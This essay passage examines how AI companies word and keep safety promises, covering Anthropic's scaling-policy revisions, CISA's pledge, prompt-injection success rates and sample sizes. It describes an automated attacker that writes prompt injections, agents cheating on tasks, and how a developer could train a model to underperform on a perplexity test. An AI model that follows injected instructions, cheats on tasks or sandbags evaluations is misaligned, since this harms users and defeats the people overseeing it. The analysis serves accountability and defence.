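According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report, a major factor in the Fukushima Daiichi accident was the widespread assumption in Japan that the country's nuclear plants were so safe that an accident of this size was "simply unthinkable". The operators accepted this assumption and neither the regulators nor the government challenged it, so Japan was not sufficiently prepared. In 2008, engineers at TEPCO, the plant's owner, calculated that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at the site. The company asked outside experts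 to review the method but took no precautions in the meantime.

British officials had mainly wanted to keep the public calm. In Japan, TEPCO had told people that no severe accident could happen at its nuclear plants, so it could not openly prepare for one without contradicting itself. In 2012 a TEPCO reform task force admitted that the company had feared people might see new safeguards against severe accidents as evidence that the existing plants were unsafe. It had also feared that opponents of nuclear power might use the improvements against it in court.

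If the company that sells the bill-paying agent had advertised it as safe, it would face the same problem when one of its engineers proposed a limit of 50 euros per payment. Customers would ask why a safe agent needed a limit, and anyone who had already lost 5,000 euros would ask why the limit had not come sooner. If the company had instead published the 12 attacks that succeeded in its test of 1,000, it could introduce the limit as a response to them.

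## Promising a result, an effort or a procedure

Once the company that sells the bill-paying agent admits that thieves sometimes succeed, customers will want to know what it promises to do about them. It can't promise to stop every theft. It may even break a promise about its own conduct, because budgets shrink and managers change their minds. Philosophers have asked how anyone can sincerely promise what they may fail to do, and lawyers have worked out what different kinds of promise require.

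### Promising against the evidence

In *Speech Acts* (1969), the philosopher John Searle gave the usual condition for a sincere promise, that the speaker intends to keep it. He also held that people can promise only their own future acts. A mother can't promise that her son will apologise, though she can promise to see that he does. By this test, a company that says "No thief will ever succeed" has not made a proper promise, because the outcome also depends on the thief.

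A person can intend to do something without being sure of success. Donald Davidson gave the example of a man who presses hard on his pen, intending to make ten carbon copies, although he doubts that the pressure will reach the last sheet. But a promise also invites someone else to plan around it. A borrower who says "I will repay you on Friday" but thinks he has a 50% chance of doing so misleads the lender, however firmly he intends to pay.

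Berislav Marušić discusses this problem in *Evidence and Agency* (2015). Suppose a smoker promises her husband that she will quit, knowing that most people who try fail. She seems irrational if she believes she will succeed, because the evidence is against it, and insincere if she believes she may well fail. She could promise only to try, but Marušić rejects this solution, and her husband would probably notice the difference.

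Marušić answers that when something is up to us, we decide what we will do rather than predict it, and the reasons that make a decision rational differ from those that make a prediction rational. He argues that the smoker, who is deciding whether to quit, can rationally believe that she will if quitting matters enough to her, even though a doctor predicts that she has a one in ten chance.

One objection is that this permits wishful thinking. A smoker who has relapsed nine times has evidence that she may relapse again, and it would be foolish to ignore it. Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul defended a more cautious view in 2019. They argued that someone with a difficult goal may reasonably demand more evidence than an onlooker would before concluding that she will fail, but may not disregard the evidence.

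Marušić's answer is also less helpful to the person who receives the promise. The husband cannot decide whether his wife will quit, so he seems to have only the doctor's prediction to rely on. Marušić has argued that trusting someone means taking their word rather than calculating the odds. That is plausible for a marriage, but a regulator who trusted a developer in this way would be risking other people's lives.

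By this argument, an AI company can promise to switch payments off after 21 successful attacks, because it controls that decision, but it can't promise that thieves won't find a new kind of attack. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to the idea that building AI is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice", because the people who build it can change the odds. His objection holds for Anthropic's own choices, but Anthropic can only predict what attackers and rival companies will do.

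A company is also less able than a smoker to decide now what it will do later, because other people may be in charge by then. It should therefore give its future managers a reason to keep the promise. For example, it could write the promise into its customers' contracts, or give an outsider the power to stop payments.

Companies that make many promises should expect to break some. Suppose that a company makes 20 promises, each with a 95 per cent chance of being kept, and that these chances are independent. The chance that it keeps them all is:

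0.95^20 ≈ 36 per cent

The company is therefore nearly twice as likely to break at least one promise as to keep them all, even if it made each one sincerely. It should say in advance how it will report and remedy any broken promise.

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework, in 2023. In October 2024 it listed four ways it had fallen short of the policy's letter in the first year. In one case, tests were three days late. In another, some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that the danger was minimal each time. It dealt with three of the four partly by changing the policy, for example by extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

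### What counts as breach, and who can tell

French lawyers distinguish an obligation to achieve a result from an obligation of means, a distinction that the jurist René Demogue set out in the 1920s. In 1936, France's highest civil court considered the case of a woman named Mercier, who was injured by X-ray treatment of her nose. The court held that a doctor promises conscientious and attentive care in line with established science, not a cure. A patient who sues must therefore prove that the care fell short. French courts held carriers to the stricter duty of bringing passengers to their destination unharmed. An injured passenger had to prove only the injury, and the carrier could escape liability only by proving an outside cause that it could not have prevented.

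The UNIDROIT Principles, model rules for international commercial contracts, contain a similar distinction in Article 5.1.4. A party with a duty to achieve a specific result must achieve it, while a party with a duty of best efforts must make the efforts that a reasonable person of the same kind would make in the same circumstances. Where the kind of duty is unclear, judges should consider the contract's wording and price, how risky achieving the result normally is, and how much the other party can influence it, under Article 5.1.5.

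For the bill-paying agent, these factors suggest a duty of best efforts to stop thefts, because success is uncertain and customers choose which accounts the agent can reach. They suggest a duty of result for the 50-euro payment limit, because the company controls the payment program. Advertising the agent with the words "It is safe" would make the company's duty less clear, as McGee's words about a perfect hand made his.

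A company can also promise a procedure, make a promise that takes effect only under a stated condition, or publish a goal without promising to meet it. The company that sells the agent could make statements of all these kinds:

| Kind | Example | What counts as breach | Who can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | "No payment will exceed 50 euros." | One payment of 51 euros | The customer, from a bank statement |
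| Effort | "We will do our best to stop thieves." | Doing less than a reasonable company would | An expert with access to the company's records |
| Procedure | "We will run 1,000 new attacks every quarter and publish the result." | A quarter with no test or no published result | Anyone, if the result is missing; an auditor, if the company faked the test |
| If-then | "If more than 20 attacks succeed, we will switch payments off." | Payments stay on after a count of 21 | Anyone, provided that the count is honest |
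| Public goal | "We aim to get below 5 by December." | Failing to report on progress, but not missing the goal | Anyone |

Best efforts are hard to judge in a new industry. If a court asks what a reasonable AI developer would have done, it will probably look at what other developers do, and if all of them are careless, the standard will be low. A company can make its promise easier to check by stating how much it will spend or how many people it will employ. GovAI suggested that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. In 2025, Anthropic had estimated that protecting its models from theft would take roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees, but it worded this as an expectation rather than a commitment.

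A procedure is easier to promise because the company controls every step. But it can follow the procedure perfectly while its product becomes more dangerous. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has followed its policy's main procedures. The review is supposed to focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a good result would not show that the models are safe.

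If-then promises are useful when nobody knows how dangerous a future model will be, because the company has to act only if the danger appears. Their weakness is that somebody must decide whether the condition has been met. Suppose switching payments off would cost the company 2 million euros in sales. Its testers find 20 clear successes and one doubtful case, in which the agent prepared a payment to the thief but crashed before sending it. A manager who is accountable for the lost sales should not decide whether the doubtful case counts.

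### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic based the first version of its policy, published in September 2023, on if-then promises. The company promised to "pause the scaling" of new models or delay their release if its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the matching safety procedures, according to a passage that Mowshowitz reproduces. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes the policy in its introduction as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

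Under the 2025 version, Anthropic tested its models against capability thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. If it could not show that a model was well below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it and apply stronger safeguards. If those were not ready, it would use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If that was impossible, it would withdraw the model from customers or delete its weights, depending on which safeguard was missing. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected to need the harshest steps only rarely.

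An escape clause in footnote 17 said Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and urge the US government to regulate. GovAI notes that the 2023 version had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe, and that Anthropic broadened the clause in the second version. The promise was therefore always conditional, but people who read only the introduction would not have known that.

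Anthropic also changed some requirements shortly before they would have applied. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to write the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. On 14 May it removed theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats that its next security level, ASL-3, had to withstand. Eight days later it put ASL-3 into effect for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4.

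Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting access to one without safeguards. It thought jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, were more likely to cause this than theft. Anthropic may well be right, but when a company narrows a requirement eight days before it has to meet it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has corrected a mistake or excused itself from the requirement.

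A similar case occurred in February 2026, when the policy still had a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company would have to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk from models that pursue goals of their own. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish. Two weeks later, it removed the threshold from the policy. The change may have made little difference to safety, because Anthropic had already published a sabotage risk report that covered much of the same material.

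### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer implies that the company would pause on its own. Anthropic kept some commitments that apply whatever its competitors do, such as maintaining its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. It moved other measures, including security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing its models, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

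Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) concedes that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it could not later change course. But he points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers did not keep to similar commitments.

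Anthropic's main reason for the change was the collective action problem, in which a careful developer stops while careless ones carry on. GovAI reports another reason, that the old policy created a perverse incentive. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold means an expensive upgrade or a pause, a company has a strong motive to read unclear test results as negative. The public may then get a less accurate account of the danger than if the company could admit the problem and carry on.

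The critics are angry mainly about how Anthropic's staff had described the old policy. Mowshowitz quotes someone complaining that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic had evidently not read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, commented on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. He recalled more than a dozen such conversations, but made an exception for Karnofsky, whose comments had seemed consistent to him. Another commenter disagreed about Karnofsky, noting that he had written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

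Habryka thinks the old policy was obviously unworkable and Anthropic should never have published it. He does not think Anthropic should have kept the promise, but he does think a company should answer for breaking its promises. Sam Bowman of Anthropic defended the rewrite as an attempt to find out which firm commitments have the most leverage now that coordination looks less likely. Habryka replied that a company still trying out different commitments has not made a firm one.

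A commitment may be worthless if the speaker can revise it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that someone bound only to himself is not bound, because whoever can bind can also release. Only the smoker's husband can release her from her promise. At Anthropic, the board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. Mowshowitz concludes from the original filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. In either case, the people who relied on the promise have no say in changing it.

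A promise that the speaker can withdraw still has some value. Anthropic did build the ASL-3 protections that its policy called for. Mowshowitz, who thinks the company broke important promises, counts those protections among the policy's successes, along with the similar frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted. A company that withdraws a promise loses some of its reputation. The risk of that loss can make a company test its models on time or hire more security staff, but it is probably too small to make a leading developer stop work for a year while its rivals continue.

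GovAI says its first reaction to the rewrite was rather negative, particularly because Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. A pause would have been a credible signal that the company considered the danger serious. GovAI expects the public would react less strongly if Anthropic instead called the danger unacceptable in a risk report and carried on. It still came to prefer openly withdrawing the promise over pausing and falling behind, or keeping the promise and then using the escape clause. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change before it had to break its word.

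Both are right that candour was better than a silent breach, but only outsiders can argue that Anthropic would not have kept its promise anyway. GovAI can predict that Anthropic would not pause, and it had thought a pause unlikely. Anthropic can't give that prediction as its own reason, because it decides whether to pause. A husband who withdraws his marriage vow because he would probably have been unfaithful is being honest, but he is treating his own choices as something he can only predict.

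Anthropic's better reason is that it now believes pausing alone could do more harm than good. If true, that is a good reason to decide differently. But the company could have foreseen in 2023 that competitors might not follow its example, and could have promised to pause only if its main rivals did too. That promise would have impressed fewer people, but those who relied on it would have known its conditions.

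### "We will" and "we expect"

The verbs in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, largely show how much the company is promising. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February.

Anthropic writes that it "will maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. This is a promise of a result that the company controls, so the company can break the promise. It may have done so in the weeks after the February rewrite, when the classifiers were still switched off on the platforms its contractors used. Outsiders learned of that gap only because Anthropic disclosed it.

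The company also sets a more ambitious standard, which is to have a strong argument that its models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It writes only that it "expects" to meet this standard and "cannot make guarantees" against attackers who keep adapting. This is a prediction, like McGee's remark that Hawkins would spend three or four days in hospital. If it is wrong, Anthropic will have been mistaken but will not have broken a promise. Offering only a prediction is honest, since Anthropic does not control the attackers. However, it does control whether it keeps offering a model once it can no longer make the strong argument, and it makes no unconditional promise about that.

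Anthropic promises either to keep its safeguards as its risk reports describe them or to report noteworthy changes, generally in a later risk report. It can therefore drop a safeguard without breaking its promise, as long as it reports the change. This lets it correct mistakes, but the public may not hear of a change for several months.

Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals. In the first, it has developed, or is about to develop, a model that crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. If Anthropic's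 safeguards are weaker than theirs, it must delay until its own are as good.

Suppose three companies have such models and one of them is careless. Anthropic is not alone in the lead, and its competitors are not all careful, so neither promise applies. Yet the public has more reason to worry than in either of the situations the promises cover. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause even in cases its promises don't cover, but nobody outside the company could tell whether it had considered one strongly enough. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in, so it would have to use its own judgement.

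### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

The threshold for automated AI research became relevant in the autumn. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers it met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and even greater acceleration seems likely to follow.

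In Anthropic's example, a normal year's gains in computing power and methods have the same effect as multiplying a model's computing power by 9. A year at double the rate achieves as much as two normal years, which is equivalent to multiplying computing power by 9 × 9 = 81. Researchers who work twice as fast would not necessarily achieve this, because doubling the research work may not double the results.

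Anthropic had changed the definition twice since February. In April it clarified that it meant the progress of AI, not the productivity of researchers. In July it excluded the case in which AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic declared the threshold met four months after the second change, although a suspicious reader might have thought the changes were meant to delay that declaration.

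Anthropic made the declaration in its share prospectus. Zinner (2026) compared three versions of the prospectus in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models" and by how fast it was progressing overall. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card was about a single model, while the prospectus was about the pace of the company's research.

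Under the May 2025 policy, a very similar determination would have required Anthropic, at a minimum, to secure its models against theft by hostile states. The highest threshold for AI research then covered a doubling of progress that the company either observed or projected. Anthropic also promised to specify the necessary safeguards before training or deploying any model that reached the threshold. If it could not provide the required security in time, it would have had to hold back its models or use the escape clause. In 2026, less than nine months before it met the new threshold, Anthropic turned this security requirement into a recommendation for the industry.

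Critics can fairly say that Anthropic removed the promise shortly before it would have mattered. But the episode also gives some support to the argument about perverse incentives. According to METR, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the company's July models had not crossed the threshold. A company facing a pause could have used those doubts to wait for firmer data. Anthropic instead made the declaration based on a forecast, perhaps because doing so now had so few consequences. The lawyers who prepared the prospectus may also have wanted investors to know.

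Anthropic's current policy does list several steps that the company "will" take at the threshold:

- Carry out ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers.
- Keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. Anthropic calls this an "eyes on everything" state.
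- Assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings, and test whether its methods would catch a badly behaved model.
- Become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its reward programme combined.
- Publish risk reports on all of this, subject to review by at least one disinterested outside expert.

None of these steps requires a pause, and the policy sets no deadline for them. It is also unclear how binding they are. Anthropic writes "we will", but it explains in a footnote that the list only summarises commitments made elsewhere. Most of the steps correspond to items on its safety roadmap, which it describes as public goals and not hard commitments. If the central logs were still incomplete in a year, Anthropic could say it had missed a goal, while a critic could quote "we will" and call it a breach.

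Some of the work came before the declaration. Anthropic launched the security projects by April and, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, achieved a version of the jailbreak goal in October. In the prospectus, the company said only that it was evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold and that further reports would follow.

The promise of outside review should be the most useful to the public, but its wording doesn't make clear when the review is required. One section of the policy requires Anthropic to obtain a full review only if a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that the company has concluded crosses the threshold. In November, Anthropic concluded that it had met the threshold because of its pace of research and its expectations for future models. Under a literal reading, the company may have met the threshold without having any model that crosses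 it, in which case this requirement does not yet apply. But the policy's list of steps at the threshold also includes outside review. The responsible scaling officer, an Anthropic employee, decides how to interpret the policy.

Outsiders can't check the forecast behind the declaration either. Zinner points out that the prospectus does not state which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR saw a good deal of the company's internal data, but says Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing some material, including forecasts for future models. At least 200 employees have the right to read the full risk reports, and they can report suspected violations of the policy anonymously. Until July, all staff with regular clearance could read the full reports.

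Anthropic has made one promise whose breach anyone could detect, which is to publish a risk report every three to six months. The last one came out on 14 August 2026, so the next is due by the middle of February 2027. The policy requires the company to discuss in each report whether it has crossed the relevant thresholds and to list any roadmap goals it has missed. A reader could also check whether an outside reviewer had seen the whole report and whether the company had named a model that crosses the threshold.

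## Commitments to measurable improvement

A company can publish every report it has promised while its product gets no safer. Customers of the bill-paying agent would rather hear that thieves will succeed less often next year. The company doesn't control how many thieves will try or how clever they will be, but it can set the rules of a test and promise that the agent will do better on it.

Outsiders can check a promise of this kind if it contains five things (the examples are invented):

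- A defined measure, such as the number of successful attacks in a test of 1,000 with published rules.
- A baseline: "In March, 12 attacks succeeded."
- A date: "By 31 December, no more than 6 will."
- A consequence for missing the target: "If more succeed, the agent will draft payments but not send them."
- Someone other than the company who checks, such as a security firm that designs and runs the attacks.

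A company that leaves one of these out can often keep its word without improving anything. If it gives no baseline, it can present 12 successful attacks as progress even if there were 6 the year before. If it gives no date, it can always say the work is going well. The consequence should be serious enough to matter, but not so severe that nobody believes the company would carry it out; few customers would believe a promise to close the business after a seventh successful attack.

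### Error budgets

People who run large websites have worked with targets like this for years. In *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), Google's engineers explained why they don't aim for a service that never fails. Users reach it through phones and home networks that fail much more often, so they wouldn't notice the last fraction of a per cent. The engineers instead choose a target, such as 99.9 per cent availability, and treat the remainder as an "error budget". Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the budget is:

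0.001 × 43,200 ≈ 43 minutes

If a faulty update takes the service down for half an hour, 13 minutes of the downtime budget remain. While the team has budget left, its programmers may keep releasing features. Once they have used it up, they stop releasing features and work on reliability until the service is back within its target. Programmers usually want to release features, and operators want to leave a working system alone. Both can accept the count because they agreed on the limit before anyone knew the result.

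The limit of 20 successful attacks on the bill-paying agent works the same way. A budget for real thefts would be harder to keep honestly, because software can record every minute a website is down, but the company learns of a theft only if a victim notices and complains. A customer also may never get stolen money back, whereas someone who finds a website down can try again in an hour.

A developer could set an error budget for lapses in its safeguards, such as the minutes in which its classifiers are switched off. It could not sensibly set one for pandemics, because even one would be a disaster. The gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms would have used up a 43-minute budget within the first hour. A budget works only if the developer records the lapses, and logging was also off on those platforms.

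### The Secure by Design pledge

In May 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) invited makers of business software to promise improvement in public. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* has seven goals:

- Get more customers to use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.
- Reduce the use of default passwords that are the same on every copy of a product.
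- Reduce at least one whole class of flaws, such as those that allow SQL injection.
- Get customers to install more security patches.
- Publish a policy that lets outsiders test the products without fear of a lawsuit.
- Publish accurate and timely records of flaws.
- Give customers better evidence of break-ins, such as logs.

Each company promised a good-faith effort for one year. It was supposed to publish any measurable progress, but if it made none, CISA only encouraged it to explain why. The company chose its own measure and could decide which products to start with. There was no penalty for failure, and CISA states that it "does not enforce nor verify adherence". The goal with the clearest test was the policy on outside testing, since it depended only on whether the company had published one by the end of the year.

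Sixty-eight companies signed CISA's secure-by-design pledge on the first day, and 248 had signed six months later. In The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*, Cable, who helped lead the project, said the companies had published "maybe 15 or so" concrete reports by then. He thought the results had exceeded expectations. CISA did not plan to remove companies that did nothing, because it wanted their customers to see who had failed to follow through. It also hoped an independent organisation would judge progress, so that CISA would not be both "the convener and the arbiter".

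Some companies' progress reports were more informative than others. In The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge*, Amazon Web Services said that nearly 700,000 customers had enrolled in multi-factor authentication for the first time since April 2024. That probably prevented many break-ins, but without the total number of customers, readers cannot tell whether most of them now have this protection. Fortinet said that automatic updates had "measurably increased" the installation of patches but gave no figure. Okta's report was more useful because it said that 91 per cent of administrators used multi-factor authentication, set a target of 100 per cent, and admitted that the company had not yet finished four of the seven goals.

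It is hard to know how much of this was due to the pledge. On the day it signed, Amazon said it was already "well aligned" with the goals, and the security company Sophos had required multi-factor authentication before then. Several signers praised the goals as realistic or reachable, as one would expect from companies that had already met some of them.

The two officials who led the initiative, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, resigned in April 2025, a few weeks before the first signers' one-year deadline. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) described the initiative's future as "in limbo". In June 2025, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed only ten companies. It omitted Okta and Sophos, which had both described their progress to The Record. At least 58 of the first 68 signers had passed their deadline without appearing on the list. To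 check whether one of them had kept its commitments, a customer would have had to search that company's website.

Lord and Zabierek have since founded their own software safety organisation to develop the work further (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*).

### "More secure with every iteration"

OpenAI set itself a looser goal in December 2025, when it described a security update for the agent in its Atlas browser. It conceded that prompt injection will probably never be fully "solved" and said its goal was to make Atlas "meaningfully more secure with every iteration". It gave no attack success rate for the agent before or after the update, and no date by which customers should expect a particular result. If a later version let more attacks through, OpenAI could still point to better monitoring and say that Atlas had become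 more secure overall.

OpenAI could probably have measured the improvement. It had used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections. This model tests each attack in a simulator, reads a record of the browser agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the attack several times before settling on it. It found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed, and some of its attacks led the agent through dozens or hundreds of harmful steps. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks that had worked. It could have run the attack-writing model against the agent before and after this training and published both success rates.

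A fair reason to hesitate is that OpenAI expects its automated attacker to improve as its language models do, so the attacker's success rate could rise even as the agent got better at defending itself. But OpenAI could have explained this in a sentence beside the figures.

In August 2025, Anthropic published test results for a trial version of Claude that works inside the Chrome browser. In 123 test cases, attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without new safeguards and 11.2 per cent with them. In November 2025, it reported a rate of about 1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 in the browser, and warned that this was still a meaningful risk. The November test used a different attacker, so the fall from 11.2 to 1 per cent doesn't measure how much the product improved. Anthropic was also reporting past results, and made no promise about the next version.

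OpenAI could have written its goal for Atlas as a promise that might fail (the figures are invented):

"In December 2025, attacks on Atlas succeeded in 2 per cent of 2,500 attempts. In June 2026 an outside company with the same time and tools will make 2,500 new attempts. If more than 1 per cent succeed, Atlas will stop sending emails and making purchases until a new version passes."

To keep this promise, OpenAI would have to aim well below 1 per cent. If the true rate were exactly 1 per cent, chance alone would push the result over the limit almost half the time. At a true rate of 0.7 per cent, Atlas would fail only about 3 times in 100. If the rate had stayed at 2 per cent, Atlas would almost never pass.

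### How many attacks it takes to show an improvement

Small tests can't show small improvements. Suppose that 12 of 1,000 attacks on the bill-paying agent succeed in one quarter and 6 of 1,000 succeed in the next. This wouldn't establish that the company had halved the rate, because even if the true rate had been 0.9 per cent in both quarters, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five.

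Statisticians can work out how large a test needs to be. They usually want 95 per cent confidence, meaning that two equally good versions will appear to differ only 5 per cent of the time. They also want 80 per cent power, meaning that the test will detect a real improvement of the stated size four times out of five. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, the number of attacks needed on each version is approximately:

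n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the required confidence and the 0.84 from the required power. The square brackets contain the chance variation in the two results, and the bottom line contains the difference that the testers hope to detect. For rates of 1 and 2 per cent:

n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

The company therefore needs about 2,300 attacks on each version, or 4,600 in all. An automated attacker could run these quickly, but a human tester who needed half an hour for each would take more than a year.

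Improvement also becomes harder to demonstrate as a product gets safer. Showing that the attack success rate fell from 20 to 10 per cent takes about 200 attacks on each version, while showing a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent takes about 23,500. A company with a good agent may therefore be unable to prove that this quarter's version is better than last quarter's. It could instead promise to keep the rate below a stated limit, or to report improvement once a year.

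All these figures assume that the attacks are independent, so slight variations on 20 emails would not count as 2,300 attacks.

### Lower rates and more victims

A company can halve the risk to each customer and still cause more harm. Suppose that the bill-paying agent has 100,000 customers and thieves succeed 200 times a year. The company then halves the rate of theft per customer, while the number of customers triples. The number of thefts changes by a factor of:

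0.5 × 3 = 1.5

Thieves now succeed 300 times a year, 50 per cent more than before, yet the company can truthfully advertise that its agent is twice as safe. The true increase might be larger, because a popular product gives thieves more reason to study it.

A promise about the total would commit the company more firmly than one about the rate. If it promised no more than 200 thefts next year and expected its customers to triple, it would have to cut the rate by two-thirds or stop accepting new customers as thefts approached 200.

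### Gaming and stale tests

A company that promises to improve a number has a reason to improve it by any means available. For example, a software maker that promised fewer published flaws could keep its promise by looking for them less carefully. CISA foresaw this problem and warned readers of the pledge not to treat a rising number of published flaws as a bad sign, because companies that report more fully will publish more. In June 2024, Microsoft began publishing records of critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't need to do anything to fix them. This change would have raised its total even if its software had stayed the same.

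A test also becomes less informative once a developer trains on its results. OpenAI trains Atlas on the attacks that succeeded, so a later version should resist those attacks particularly well. If OpenAI reran them and reported a lower success rate, customers would learn little about how Atlas responds to new attacks.

If the testers write new attacks every quarter, a change in the result might be due to the attacks and not the agent. A better agent might even get a worse score because the attacks had improved. To avoid this, the company can keep the old version and have testers attack both versions in the same month. The testers should spend equal time on each version and develop attacks for each one separately, since an attack written for the old version may fail on the new one for trivial reasons.

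An outside tester can at least apply the same rules to every company. In early December 2026 Gray Swan, the security company whose prompt injection test Anthropic cited, launched a public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Among other things, it measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. No developer chose the scenarios to favour its own model, and the gap between Astra and Gemini is far too large to be chance.

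Smaller gaps are weaker evidence, because thousands of runs of 25 scenarios still cover only 25 kinds of temptation. Developers who learn the scenarios can also train their models on similar ones. Gray Swan would then need to replace some scenarios regularly and test older models on the new ones, so that readers could still compare results over time.

### Perplexity as a yardstick for limits

The problem of gaming became important in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. He suggested perplexity as a shared measure (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). Perplexity gauges how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and the limits would be based only partly on it (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*, 2026).

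To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text and notes the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. (In practice, models work with pieces of words.) If the probabilities for n words are p₁, p₂ and so on, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a text has two words, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/16, and the perplexity is 4, which means the model's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

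A regulator might like this measure because a computer can calculate it without human judges, and every developer can use the same text. A week after Pachocki's proposal, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The Next Web reported that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

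Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on prediction alone would also give developers close to it good reason to do more reinforcement learning, because a model trained by trial and reward to break into computers may become far more dangerous without getting any better at predicting text.

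A perplexity limit also reverses the usual incentive to cheat. On an ordinary benchmark, a company wants a good score, so testers keep the questions secret to stop it from training on the answers. Under a perplexity limit, a company that wants to avoid extra safeguards would prefer its model to look worse at prediction than it is. Keeping the test texts secret wouldn't prevent that, because the company could train the model to give slightly too little probability to the right words in any text.

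Kaplan's objections are strong against a rule that uses perplexity alone, but weaker against one that also tests what a model can do, such as with hacking exercises, since a developer would have to game all the measures at once. As competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI may each prefer a measure that suits their own models. By publishing Anthropic's figures, Kaplan at least made it easier for outsiders to judge whether that is happening.

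### What researchers found when they checked

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft and reporting on safety. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had kept them.

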